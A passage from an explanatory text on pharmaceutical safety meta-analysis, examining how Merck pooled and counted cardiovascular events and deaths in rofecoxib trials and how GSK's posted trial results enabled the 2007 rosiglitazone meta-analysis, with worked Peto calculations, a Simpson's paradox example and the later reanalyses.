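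Jüni and colleagues suspected that Merck's composite had diluted an excess of heart attacks. The Alzheimer's trials had no such excess, with about 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. The overall ratio of rofecoxib to placebo fell below 1 because there were fewer strokes and related events on rofecoxib, 9 against 19. Seven people on placebo had a blocked carotid artery, compared with one on rofecoxib, which looks more like luck than a benefit of the drug.

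Merck kept the naproxen and non-naproxen trials apart for cardiovascular events partly because naproxen suppresses platelets more fully than the other painkillers, and partly because the two groups' results differed. It merged them for stomach problems because those results agreed. Choosing a split after seeing the data is usually suspect, but Senn's argument against mixing comparators supports this one.

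Merck's pool would have looked fairly reassuring even without the split by comparator. Averaging the three rows by their precision gives a relative risk of about 1.12 (0.83 to 1.52), though this ignores that some rofecoxib patients appear in more than one row. Jüni and colleagues got 2.24 for heart attacks and 1.55 for the same composite that Merck used. The choice of outcome therefore explains part of the gap between the two pools, and the choice of trials and the event counts explain the rest.

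"No evidence for an excess" was a fair description of the 0.84 estimate, but the interval still included an increase of more than a third. *Current perspective on the cardiovascular effects of coxibs*, a later review by Konstam and Weir, cited the pooled placebo trials as evidence against a clinically relevant tendency to cause clots, but also asked for more placebo-controlled data. Merck's chief executive was less guarded in November 2004, when, according to HCPLive, he told a Senate committee that until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events.

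Merck kept updating the pool until June 2003, when it covered 28 trials and more than 32,000 patients, and the comparison with placebo hardly changed. The completed Alzheimer's trials gave a relative risk of 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53) for adjudicated clotting events, but patients on rofecoxib had fewer events than those on placebo in the first 18 months and more after that. Merck did not find the same pattern in the rest of the pool and attributed it to chance. A year later, the event rates in APPROVe's two arms also appeared to separate at about 18 months.

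Checking the other trials was sensible, but they could hardly have settled the question. Apart from APPROVe, which was still blinded, the only placebo-controlled trial that followed people for more than 18 months on average was the Alzheimer's trial that had prompted the question.

### Counting deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from a lawsuit to compare Merck's internal analyses of these trials with what the company told the FDA and published. The treatment trial assigned 692 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or to placebo for a year. The prevention trial, which lasted up to four years, tested whether the drug delayed Alzheimer's in 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment. Unlike many of Merck's trials, both followed participants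 after they stopped taking the tablets.

An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death in the person's assigned trial arm, even if the person had stopped treatment. An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths during treatment or soon afterwards. Merck's standard limit was 14 days after treatment ended.

Either method can miss a harm. If a drug is dangerous only while people take it, a long drug-free follow-up adds unrelated deaths to both arms and dilutes the difference between them. If the danger persists after people stop, or if they stop because the drug is already making them ill, an on-treatment analysis leaves out some of the deaths the drug caused. In APPROVe, more people quit rofecoxib than placebo, most often because of high blood pressure or swelling. Some of those at greatest risk of a heart attack may therefore have left the on-treatment count early.

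In April 2001, a Merck statistician combined the two Alzheimer's trials in an intention-to-treat analysis. Of the 1,069 people on rofecoxib, 34 died, compared with 12 of the 1,078 on placebo. The hazard ratio, adjusted for age and sex, was 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77). In July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with 29 deaths among 1,067 people on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

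Psaty and Kronmal attribute the difference mainly to on-treatment counting, but judging by their own figures, this seems to explain only part of it. For the prevention trial, Merck's report left out deaths more than 14 days after treatment, and the count was 15 against 9 instead of 21 against 9. For the treatment trial, the report included deaths up to three months after the trial had ended, and the count was 14 against 8, compared with 13 against 3 in the internal analysis. Merck's researchers published a strict on-treatment count for the treatment trial in 2004, which was 9 against 2.

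These counts can be combined in different ways. Adding up the columns distorts the result little here, because both trials split their participants almost equally between treatment groups.

| Deaths counted in the treatment trial | Deaths counted in the prevention trial | Total, rofecoxib v placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the year plus 14 days, on or off the drug: 13 v 3 | All follow-up: 21 v 9 | 34 v 12 (internal analysis) | 2.86 (1.49 to 5.49) |
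| Until three months after the trial: 14 v 8 | On treatment plus 14 days: 15 v 9 | 29 v 17 (sent to the FDA) | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |
| On treatment plus 14 days: 9 v 2 | On treatment plus 14 days: 15 v 9 | 24 v 11 | 2.20 (1.08 to 4.46) |
| Until three months after the trial: 14 v 8 | All follow-up: 21 v 9 | 35 v 17 | 2.08 (1.17 to 3.68) |

These counts can be paired in six ways. The internal analysis used the pairing with the largest relative risk, and the report to the FDA used the one with the smallest, which is also the only one whose interval includes 1. The two documents may have had different cut-off dates, so the counting rules may not explain the whole difference in deaths between them. Still, either rule would have shown an excess if Merck had applied it consistently. Slides for a company meeting in November 2001 also covered a third Alzheimer's trial, which Merck had stopped early,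 and gave a relative risk of 2.43 (p = 0.015) on treatment and 2.56 (p = 0.001) by intention to treat.

The FDA noticed the excess anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the prevention trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the deaths and had considered whether it was ethical to continue. Merck answered that the trial had no safety board and that it had not given the ethics committees the data because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It called the differences "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial continued until 2003, about two years after the internal analysis, and in that time another 20 people died in the rofecoxib arm and 12 in the placebo arm. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped it early, partly because more people on rofecoxib were also developing Alzheimer's disease (hazard ratio 1.46, 1.09 to 1.94).

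When both trials were complete, Kronmal counted 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33). Heart disease accounted for 21 of the deaths on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo, while cancer deaths were about equal, at 12 and 11. Merck's final on-treatment count was 36 deaths on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo, and the company accepted that this difference was statistically significant.

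By then the dispute was about the cause. Merck argued that no kind of event stood out enough to suggest that rofecoxib was responsible. By its count, 11 of the 36 deaths and 5 of the 19 were from cardiovascular clotting. It also distrusted the later deaths in the prevention trial, 17 against 5, because it had off-drug data for fewer than half the participants and had followed the rofecoxib group for longer. But Psaty and Kronmal wrote that off-drug information was available for most patients in the Alzheimer's trials.

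If Merck was right about the gaps, its objection is good, because an intention-to-treat analysis keeps the full benefit of randomization only when follow-up is complete. Also, 12 of those 22 deaths, 11 of them in the rofecoxib group, came more than 48 weeks after treatment stopped, which makes them hard to interpret. But the objection doesn't affect the comparison of 36 with 19.

The same choice matters for clotting events. BMJ's *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (2011) summarises a letter by Ross, Madigan, Konstam and others, researchers from both sides of the argument. In the prevention trial's off-drug follow-up, 22 people from the rofecoxib arm had clotting events, compared with 6 from the placebo arm (p = 0.02). An on-treatment analysis would exclude any of these events that happened more than 14 days after treatment stopped.

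In APPROVe, extending the count had the opposite effect. Health Imaging reports in *Lancet: Vioxx substantially increases risk of stroke, MI and death* that the increase in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths was 112% during treatment and the following 14 days, but 79% with the off-drug year included. Neither rule would always give an analyst the answer they wanted, which is a good reason to fix the rule before seeing the data and to report both results.

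### The pool from the litigation files

Joseph Ross and five colleagues asked when Merck's placebo-controlled trials, taken together, would have shown a cardiovascular risk. They obtained the participants' records through litigation and pooled 30 trials, lasting from four weeks to four years, with 20,152 participants. They counted anyone who died of any cause or had a clotting event in the heart or blood vessels, as reported by the trial investigators. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials, with 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, were unpublished.

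The cumulative results were:

| Data up to | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below 0.001 |

The estimate fell sharply in the first half of 2001. Judging from the widths of the confidence intervals, the pool held about seven times as much information in June as in December. The placebo-controlled trials that finished in those months were much too small to account for the increase, so most of the new information probably came from interim results of the Alzheimer's prevention trial. The earlier estimate of 2.18 was based on few events and was never a reliable measure of the size of the risk.

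The largest trial in the pool had 2,586 participants, exactly as many as APPROVe, the trial that ended rofecoxib's sale. The last row (2004) therefore appears to include APPROVe, and only the first three rows are relevant to what Merck could have known earlier.

Konstam and colleagues estimated a relative risk of 0.84 using data from September 2000, and Ross and colleagues estimated 1.35 using data from nine months later. The confidence intervals overlap between 1.00 and 1.38, so the results contradict each other less than the papers' conclusions do. Both pools included the Alzheimer's trials, and both estimates compared rofecoxib only with placebo, but the outcomes differed. Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause, while Konstam and colleagues used Merck's composite, which left out deaths with a known cause other than cardiovascular disease or bleeding.

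The Alzheimer's figures give a rough idea of how much this can matter. By September 2000, 32 clotting events had been reported on rofecoxib and 40 on placebo. Adding the 34 and 12 deaths from the internal analysis, and subtracting the 8 and 3 cardiovascular deaths in Merck's interim data to avoid counting them twice, gives totals of 58 and 49. This raises the relative risk from below 1 to about 1.2. The calculation is only approximate because the counts have different end dates. Using the strict on-treatment deaths instead, 24 and 11, would make the totals equal, at 48 each.

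Death from any cause has a big advantage as an outcome because nobody has to judge whether it happened, and it includes deaths the drug may cause in ways the analysts did not foresee. But the choice came late, since Psaty and Kronmal had published the excess of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials in 2008 and Ross and colleagues published their pool in 2009. Anyone who had read the earlier article would have known that including all deaths was likely to make rofecoxib look worse.

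Using investigators' reports instead of adjudicated events probably mattered less. Merck's older arthritis trials predated its adjudication procedure, and the company said it had therefore chosen a composite of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, which committees usually confirm. Merck also used investigators' reports in 2000, when it compared 32 events with 40 in the Alzheimer's trials, because the committees had reviewed few of the cases.

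Wrongly reported events normally make a drug's relative risk look smaller, as long as the doctors reporting them don't know who is on the drug. Suppose there are 20 real heart attacks on a drug and 10 on placebo, in arms of equal size, and doctors wrongly report 10 more in each. The relative risk falls from 2.0 (20 against 10) to 1.5 (30 against 20). Unadjudicated reports should therefore have lowered the relative risk that Ross and colleagues found, if they had any effect.

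Merck rejected the analysis. Its spokesman, Ron Rogers, told MDedge that it "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", but the article doesn't specify any flaws. Still, Ross and colleagues' result doesn't really answer the company's earlier point that clotting events in the Alzheimer's trials were no more common on rofecoxib, because their outcome counts deaths from any cause as well as clotting events.

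All six members of Ross's team had done paid consulting at the request of plaintiffs suing Merck, as Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* discloses. Kronmal was a paid expert witness for plaintiffs from 2005 to 2007 and was still involved in cases when the article on the Alzheimer's trials appeared. Psaty was not involved in the litigation.

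These ties are a reason to examine the researchers' choices closely, just as Merck's employment of five authors is for the 2001 pool. They are a weaker reason to doubt the death counts, because Psaty and Kronmal used only public documents and posted them online, and Merck's own briefing also shows more deaths on rofecoxib.

### What "visible by 2001" means

Ross and colleagues concluded that there was a trend towards higher risk by December 2000 and that the comparison reached p = 0.05 by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The difference between p = 0.07 in December and p = 0.05 in June is unimportant. The change in the estimate matters more, because it fell from a doubling of risk to an increase of about a third.

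Neither result was proof of harm. The June interval only just reaches 1 and would widen with any allowance for repeated looks. With four planned looks, Pocock's threshold would be about 0.018, so the April 2002 result is borderline and only the September 2004 result clearly passes. "Visible" can therefore mean that by mid-2001 Merck had a signal strong enough to justify a warning or a trial designed to measure the risk, but not that the pooled trials had established the harm.

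Whether a signal of that strength should have been enough to stop sales depends on how much harm the drug might be causing. People on placebo in the Alzheimer's trials had about 3.3 serious clotting events per 100 patient-years. If rofecoxib raised that rate by 35%, it would cause roughly one extra event a year for every 87 similar people taking it. That is a substantial risk for an elderly patient to accept while waiting for stronger statistical evidence if they could take another painkiller, although the other painkillers caused more ulcers.

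In 2002 Merck finished a protocol to measure the risk by combining APPROVe with two other placebo-controlled trials, for a total of more than 25,000 people. The protocol made adjudicated clotting events the main safety outcome and provided for a joint safety board. It also specified in advance several of the choices that the analysts later disagreed about. Merck withdrew the drug because of APPROVe's results before the joint board had met.

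The strongest evidence against rofecoxib in Merck's files in 2001 was probably the comparison of 34 deaths with 12 (p ≈ 0.001), which came from just two trials. Konstam and colleagues' article appeared seven months after that internal analysis and included both trials, but it did not report total deaths.

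## Rosiglitazone: the 2007 meta-analysis from posted results

Outsiders who wanted to pool the rofecoxib trials had to use the FDA's files or records that Merck handed over in litigation. Trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone were easier to pool because its maker had posted summaries of them on a public website. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski, both at the Cleveland Clinic, pooled those summaries with other public results and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug.

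GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone as Avandia from 1999. The drug lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes by making the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it on evidence that it lowered blood sugar. More than 65% of people with diabetes die of cardiovascular causes, but the approval trials were too small to show how the drug affected the heart. The FDA's own medical reviewer had noticed that patients gained weight and their blood fats worsened, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA's Role in the Evaluation of Avandia's Safety* (2009), the record of a June 2007 hearing. The reviewer wanted a study of long-term effects on the heart as a condition of approval. GSK and the FDA agreed on a further trial, ADOPT, but designed it to measure how long the drug controlled blood sugar. By 2006, sales had reached $3.2 billion a year, TIME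 reported.

### A lawsuit about an antidepressant

GSK's website resulted from a dispute over a different drug, the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil). The company had sponsored five trials in children and adolescents to qualify for six more months of patent protection. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had withheld results showing that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo in young people and sometimes made suicidal thoughts more likely. The lawsuit cited a 1998 internal memo about managing the release of the data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact", according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. GSK told CBS News that it had already released the data through posters, meetings and letters to doctors, and that it was settling to avoid a long and expensive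 case.

The disclosure terms of the settlement, dated August 26, 2004, turned out to matter much more than the $2.5 million GSK paid, a modest sum for the company. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* reports that GSK had to post a summary of every trial completed since December 27, 2000, the date of the merger that created the company. It also had to post older trials if their results were likely to matter to a doctor's judgement. GSK had until the end of 2005 to post this backlog, and had to post new trials of drugs already on the market within ten months of completion. The summaries had to cover the type and severity of side effects, changes of method partway through and early terminations, and GSK had to keep the registry going for ten years, as Kondro (2004) noted in *New standard of disclosure set*.

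The settlement was only partly responsible for the registry. GSK had announced a public database on June 18, about two weeks after Spitzer sued and two months before the two sides settled. The settlement made the plan binding and fixed the database's contents and deadlines, so the company could not quietly drop it or leave out a trial with unfavorable results.

GSK began posting its trial results with rosiglitazone. It was due to post results from 65 trials of the drug on September 1, 2004, and 30 employees had spent a month assembling them. Its chief medical officer, Ron Krall, later told the New York Times that GSK had known publication might cause trouble (remarks reprinted on the medical blog KevinMD, 2007).

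### From 116 trials to 42

Nissen became suspicious because of two large trials, ADOPT and DREAM. Neither had found a significant difference in heart attacks, but Nissen told TIME that the cardiovascular events were "all going the wrong direction". GSK offered to collaborate but wanted to do the calculations itself. Nissen wanted all the raw data and the freedom to publish, and they did not reach an agreement. In mid-April 2007 Nissen found the FDA's original review of rosiglitazone online, then found GSK's registry through a Google search, according to the blog Health Care Renewal (2007). The data were ready by April 24. The paper went to the *New England Journal of Medicine* on April 30, and the journal published it online on May 21.

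Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, screened 116 trials and found 48 that had a randomized comparator arm without rosiglitazone, about the same length of treatment in every arm, and more than 24 weeks on the drug. They left out six of these because no arm had any heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, counted 12 such trials on the registry, using a slightly looser rule of at least 24 weeks.

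The remaining 42 trials came from three kinds of source:

| Source | Trials | Patients on rosiglitazone | Patients on comparators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval file | 5 | 1,967 | 793 |
| GSK's registry | 35 | 9,502 | 5,961 |
| DREAM (journal article) | 1 | 2,635 | 2,634 |
| ADOPT (journal article) | 1 | 1,456 | 2,895 |
| Total | 42 | 15,560 | 12,283 |

Twenty-six of the 35 registry trials had not appeared in a journal. When a trial's journal and registry figures differed, Nissen and Wolski used the registry's. If a trial had several rosiglitazone arms, for instance at different doses, they merged those arms into one.

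Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks and those on the comparators had 72, and the pooled odds ratio was 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98, p = 0.03). For death from cardiovascular causes, the counts were 39 and 22 and the odds ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74, p = 0.06). For death from any cause, which Nissen and Wolski had not planned to analyze, the odds ratio was 1.18 (0.89 to 1.55).

The comparator was the main weakness of the rofecoxib pool, but it is a much smaller weakness here. Nissen and Wolski grouped the trials by whether the other arm received placebo, insulin, or one of two older types of diabetes pill, metformin and the sulfonylureas. The odds ratio was above 1 in every group, and it stayed about the same when they left out all the trials with an active comparator. Merck had explained the rofecoxib result by arguing that naproxen was protective, but a protective comparator could not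 easily explain the rosiglitazone result. As in the rofecoxib pool, though, there were too few events for the test to rule out a difference between the groups (p = 0.53 for heart attacks).

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged other limits. The trials were not designed to study the heart. Only DREAM described any adjudication of heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, and the trials' definitions of a heart attack were not available. Many trials were small and lasted between 24 and 52 weeks. With only summary data, Nissen and Wolski could not calculate hazard ratios. They also could not tell whether a heart attack and a cardiovascular death in the same arm had happened to the same person, so they analysed the two outcomes separately. They wrote that a large trial designed for the purpose would be more convincing than any pooled analysis, and urged GSK to give its participant records to an outside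 academic centre.

In an editorial in the same journal, Bruce Psaty and Curt Furberg agreed that the trials might have missed or misclassified some events, but still judged that the reason for prescribing the drug was now "unclear", as MDedge's *Analysis Ties Rosiglitazone to Increased MI Risk* reports. GSK strongly disagreed with the conclusions and called the evidence incomplete. A spokeswoman told TIME that the company put more weight on observational studies, an odd preference because they lack the randomized comparison that even a small trial has. GSK's objection to the method was also hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis of 42 trials it had sent the FDA in 2006, which showed a 30% to 40% higher risk. The public learned of that analysis only when the FDA responded to Nissen and Wolski's paper.

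### Peto's method by hand

Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method because many of their trials had very few events. In the earlier made-up trials, the arms were equal in size, so the expected number of heart attacks in each arm was half the trial's total. DREAM and ADOPT show the full calculation.

DREAM tested whether rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes in people at high risk of it. There were 24 heart attacks, 15 on rosiglitazone and 9 on placebo. If the drug made no difference, each arm should have had a share of the 24 in proportion to its size:

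expected heart attacks on the drug = all heart attacks × patients on the drug ÷ all patients

For DREAM that is 24 × 2,635 ÷ 5,269, or 12.00. The drug arm had 15, an excess of 3.00.

In ADOPT, 27 people on rosiglitazone had a heart attack, compared with 41 on metformin or glyburide (a sulfonylurea). But the trial had two comparator arms and only one rosiglitazone arm, so only a third of the patients (1,456 of 4,351) were taking rosiglitazone. If the risk had been the same in every arm, the expected number of heart attacks on rosiglitazone would have been 68 × 1,456 ÷ 4,351, or 22.76, so the 27 that occurred were an excess of 4.24.

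The next step is to work out how far the count in the drug arm would typically stray from the expected number by chance. Its variance is:

variance = all heart attacks × share of patients on the drug × share on the comparator × (patients without a heart attack ÷ (all patients − 1))

When heart attacks are rare, the last factor is close to 1. The variance is 5.97 for DREAM and 14.91 for ADOPT. For a given number of events, the variance is largest when the arms are the same size, so a trial with unequal arms contributes less information.

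| | DREAM | ADOPT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | 15 of 2,635 | 27 of 1,456 | |
| Heart attacks on comparator | 9 of 2,634 | 41 of 2,895 | |
| Expected on rosiglitazone | 12.00 | 22.76 | |
| Observed minus expected | 3.00 | 4.24 | 7.24 |
| Variance | 5.97 | 14.91 | 20.88 |
| Odds ratio | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.74 to 3.68 | 0.80 to 2.21 | 0.92 to 2.17 |

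As before, the analyst divides the total excess by the total variance. This gives 7.24 ÷ 20.88, or 0.347, which converts to an odds ratio of 1.41. For the confidence interval, the analyst divides 1.96 by the square root of the total variance, which gives 0.429, then subtracts this from 0.347, adds it to 0.347, and converts both results to odds ratios. The interval includes 1, and the p-value is about 0.11.

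The other trials add to the sum in the same way. The published odds ratio and interval imply a total excess of about 12.9 and a variance of about 36.1 across all the trials with heart attacks. Subtracting DREAM and ADOPT leaves an excess of 5.6 and a variance of 15.3 for the 36 smaller trials that had at least one heart attack. Their odds ratio is 1.45, with an interval from 0.88 to 2.39.

DREAM, ADOPT and the smaller trials each pointed to a harm of roughly the same size, but none was significant on its own. DREAM and ADOPT prompted Nissen to look for a harm, so the smaller trials are a fairer test of it, as the trials other than VIGOR were for rofecoxib. Leaving out DREAM and ADOPT hardly changes the rosiglitazone estimate, whereas leaving out VIGOR considerably weakened the rofecoxib one. Still, the estimate from the smaller trials is too imprecise to confirm the harm. Most of these trials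 were available only because GSK had posted their results, and without them the pooled result would not have reached significance.

The evidence was thin. By the same arithmetic, the drug arms had about 13 more heart attacks than expected, and the comparator arms 13 fewer, among nearly 28,000 people. Nissen and Wolski warned that small changes in the classification of events could alter their odds ratios. If an adjudication committee had struck out two of ADOPT's 27 heart attacks on rosiglitazone, the pooled p-value would have risen from 0.03 to about 0.053. If it had instead struck out two of the 41 in the trial's comparator arms, the p-value would have fallen to about 0.02. The pooled odds ratio would have changed by only a few hundredths either way, so this matters less to a reader who cares about the size of the risk than to one who cares whether p is below 0.05.

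Peto's method can mislead when arms are unequal, and many of these trials had far more people on rosiglitazone than on the comparator. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, tested this by simulating sets of 48 trials with the same arm sizes as the real ones. When the true odds ratio was between 1 and 2, Peto's 95% intervals contained it in 94% to 97% of the simulations, close to the intended 95%. They contained it in only 84% when the true odds ratio was 3, and in only 47% when it was 4. The method was therefore adequate for an effect as small as the one Nissen and Wolski reported. The older Mantel–Haenszel method, which also worked in the simulations with large effects, gave nearly the same interval on the real data, from 1.03 to 1.98. The choice of trials and the treatment of those without events were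 more contentious, and later reanalyses gave p-values both above and below 0.05.

### Why the totals favour the drug

Simply adding up the patients across trials gives the opposite answer. Heart attacks occurred in 86 of 15,560 people on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 of 12,283 on the comparators (0.59%). Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, calculate an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.69 to 1.29) from these totals. They mention a commentator who found the published result "intriguing" because of this reversal.

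This is Simpson's paradox, which the FDA's invented example of drugs A and B illustrated earlier. Here it happens in real data:

| Trials | Rosiglitazone | Comparators |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 15 / 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 / 2,634 (0.34%) |
| ADOPT | 27 / 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 / 2,895 (1.42%) |
| The other 40 trials | 44 / 11,469 (0.38%) | 22 / 6,754 (0.33%) |
| Sum | 86 / 15,560 (0.55%) | 72 / 12,283 (0.59%) |

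The rate is higher on rosiglitazone in every row except the last. ADOPT followed its patients for years, so a larger share of them had heart attacks in both arms. It supplied 24% of the comparator patients but only 9% of those on rosiglitazone. The smaller trials, which supplied 74% of the rosiglitazone patients, were mostly short, so few people in either arm had a heart attack. The totals therefore compare a rosiglitazone group drawn largely from short trials with a comparator group that has a larger share of patients from a long one.

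We can correct for this by spreading the rosiglitazone patients over the three rows in the same proportions as the comparator patients. At the rates in the table, 0.77% of them would then have had a heart attack instead of 0.55%, compared with 0.59% of the comparator patients. This still understates the difference, because the third row combines 40 trials with unequal arms. Its totals give an odds ratio of about 1.18, whereas comparing the arms within each trial gives 1.45.

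Rücker and Schumacher found the same pattern across all 42 trials, with the event rate tending to fall as the share of patients on rosiglitazone rose. Randomization does not prevent this, because it balances patients only within each trial. Part of the imbalance came from merging several rosiglitazone arms into one, which was reasonable but made the naive sum much worse.

I-squared and similar measures showed no heterogeneity in this pool, but they do not account for differences in how long trials last or how often participants have heart attacks.

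Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other meta-analyses and found that adding up patients across trials changed the direction of the result in nine, and in all nine the proper analysis was far from significant. Reversals are probably more likely in pools of rare harms, because sponsors often test several doses against one comparator arm and analysts may be tempted to add up the columns in order to include the many trials without events.

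The totals also give the wrong absolute risk. Rücker and Schumacher compared risks within each trial and averaged the differences. They found about 0.2 percentage points more heart attacks on rosiglitazone, or one extra for every 489 people treated, with a confidence interval that only just reached zero. If that estimate held for the almost one million Americans taking the drug in 2007, it would mean about 2,000 extra heart attacks over a treatment period similar to that in the trials. The trial participants were about 56 years old on average, so the number could be higher among older patients.

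### Posting becomes law

Nissen and Wolski could do their analysis because a state's lawsuit over another drug had forced rosiglitazone's maker to post its trial results. Most other sponsors had no such duty at the time. At the House hearing in June 2007, the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, called Avandia "a case study of the need for reform of our drug safety laws". Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act that September. The act let the FDA require safety studies of drugs already on sale and obliged sponsors to post summary results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry.

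The rules on reporting adverse events suit this kind of pooling fairly well. A sponsor must list serious adverse events by arm, however rare, and may omit only milder ones that affected 5% of an arm or fewer. A heart attack would normally count as serious. An outsider who suspects a drug is harmful can therefore often find the four numbers that Peto's method requires, even if no journal has published the trial and the sponsor has not agreed to help.

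Finding them across hundreds of trials is still slow, because investigators describe the same event in different words. In *CTG-DB*, Painter, Haguinet and Bate (2026) present free software that turns the registry into a searchable database. All three work for GSK, which paid for the project. They downloaded the whole registry in February 2026 and kept 544,315 studies, many of which have no posted results. The adverse event tables contained 138,032 different descriptions. The software matches each one to a standard medical dictionary, first looking for the identical term and then comparing pairs of letters to catch misspellings and small variations.

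The software matched only 59% of the descriptions, but these covered 95% of the reported cases because the common terms are mostly standard ones. That coverage is very good for ordinary side effects, though the missing cases matter more for rare harms. An unmatched description covers about 24 affected participants on average, compared with about 320 for a matched one, so the 5% of cases that the software misses are concentrated in unusual wordings. A researcher counting a rare event would still have to read the unmatched terms. Some matches will also be wrong, and Painter and colleagues accept that automated matching cannot fully replace checking by hand.

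Many of the limitations Nissen and Wolski faced in 2007 remain. The registry has counts for each arm but no records of individual participants, so it rarely includes rates that account for time on treatment. It also often omits how the investigators defined an event and whether a committee adjudicated it.

Painter and colleagues' demonstration of the database is also open to Simpson's paradox. They looked for bleeding in the stomach and gut with three unnamed products. They added up each product's arms across trials, did the same for the placebo arms of all the trials, and calculated odds ratios from the totals. They say that this gives up the benefit of randomization and is meant only for choosing which products to examine more closely. But such a screen can miss a harm as well as raise a false alarm. Adding up the arms in Nissen and Wolski's 42 trials gives an odds ratio of 0.94, which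 would have given no reason to look further. The database keeps each trial's arms and their sizes, so an analyst can compare them within trials instead, and Painter and colleagues suggest such methods for future work.

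## Rosiglitazone: reanalyses, a dedicated trial and shared patient data

Nissen and Wolski estimated a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack with rosiglitazone, using only summary data that included 158 heart attacks. Other analysts soon redid the calculation with different methods, GSK completed a trial designed to measure the drug's effect on the heart, and outside researchers eventually got access to participants' records. After this work, the evidence that rosiglitazone caused heart failure was strong, the estimated increase in heart attacks was smaller and still uncertain, and the apparent increase in cardiovascular deaths had mostly disappeared.

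### The company's pool and the FDA's

The pool of 42 trials that GSK had sent the FDA in August 2006 used the company's own patient data. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the FDA's commissioner, described it to Congress in June 2007. It included 8,604 patients on rosiglitazone and 5,633 on comparators. Myocardial ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes angina (chest pain) as well as heart attacks, affected 1.99% of patients on rosiglitazone and 1.51% of those on comparators, a hazard ratio of 1.31 (1.01 to 1.70).

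The FDA objected that GSK had merged patients from different trials into treatment groups instead of comparing the arms within each trial. This flaw is serious in principle but seems to have mattered little here. All but four of the trials lasted six months or less, so differences in length could not distort the totals as badly as in Nissen and Wolski's trials. When FDA statisticians compared the arms within each trial, they got an odds ratio of about 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8) for the same kind of outcome. In 2010 they extended the pool to 52 trials and estimated an odds ratio of 1.8 for heart attacks alone, with a very wide interval (1.03 to 3.25).

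Von Eschenbach explained the FDA's nine-month silence about the pool by citing a conflicting study that GSK had submitted at the same time. The study used insurance claims from 33,363 patients and found almost identical rates of hospital admission for heart attacks and artery-opening procedures, 1.75 per 100 patient-years on rosiglitazone and 1.76 on other treatments. The agency wanted to reanalyze the data first, partly because frightened patients might stop treating their diabetes. That risk was real, but the claims study was a weak reason to delay, because doctors had chosen which patients got which drug.

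In July 2007, GlaxoSmithKline argued to the FDA's advisers in *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* that there was "no consistent or systematic evidence" of more heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths than on other diabetes drugs. The company gave more weight to its long trials, to three studies of patient records covering over 500,000 people, and to laboratory findings that offered no plausible mechanism for heart attacks. The advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of ischemia, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a 2019 review of this class of drugs, but they also advised keeping it on the market.

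### How much the method mattered

Between 2007 and 2009, four groups reanalyzed the trials. George Diamond and colleagues (2007) included trials without events. NEJM Journal Watch reports that their estimates of the increase in cardiovascular deaths ranged from 17% to 51%, compared with Nissen and Wolski's 64%. *Fixed vs random effects meta-analysis in rare event studies* (Shuster, Jones and Salmon, 2007) used a random-effects method, which gives small trials more weight. Lu Tian and colleagues (2009) developed an exact method that could use every trial. Friedrich and colleagues tried several approaches.

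In some of the original trials, rosiglitazone was not the only difference between the arms. ADOPT, for example, compared it with other diabetes drugs, and some three-arm trials combined it with a second drug. When Friedrich and colleagues reanalysed the data using only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference, the estimated risks rose.

| Analysis | Main change | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
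|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski (2007) | Original analysis | p = 0.03 | p = 0.06 |
| Diamond and colleagues (2007) | Added trials without events, with a correction | Not significant | Not significant |
| Shuster and colleagues (2007) | Random-effects method | Not significant | Significant |
| Friedrich and colleagues (2009) | Only comparisons where rosiglitazone was the sole difference | p = 0.01 | p = 0.03 |
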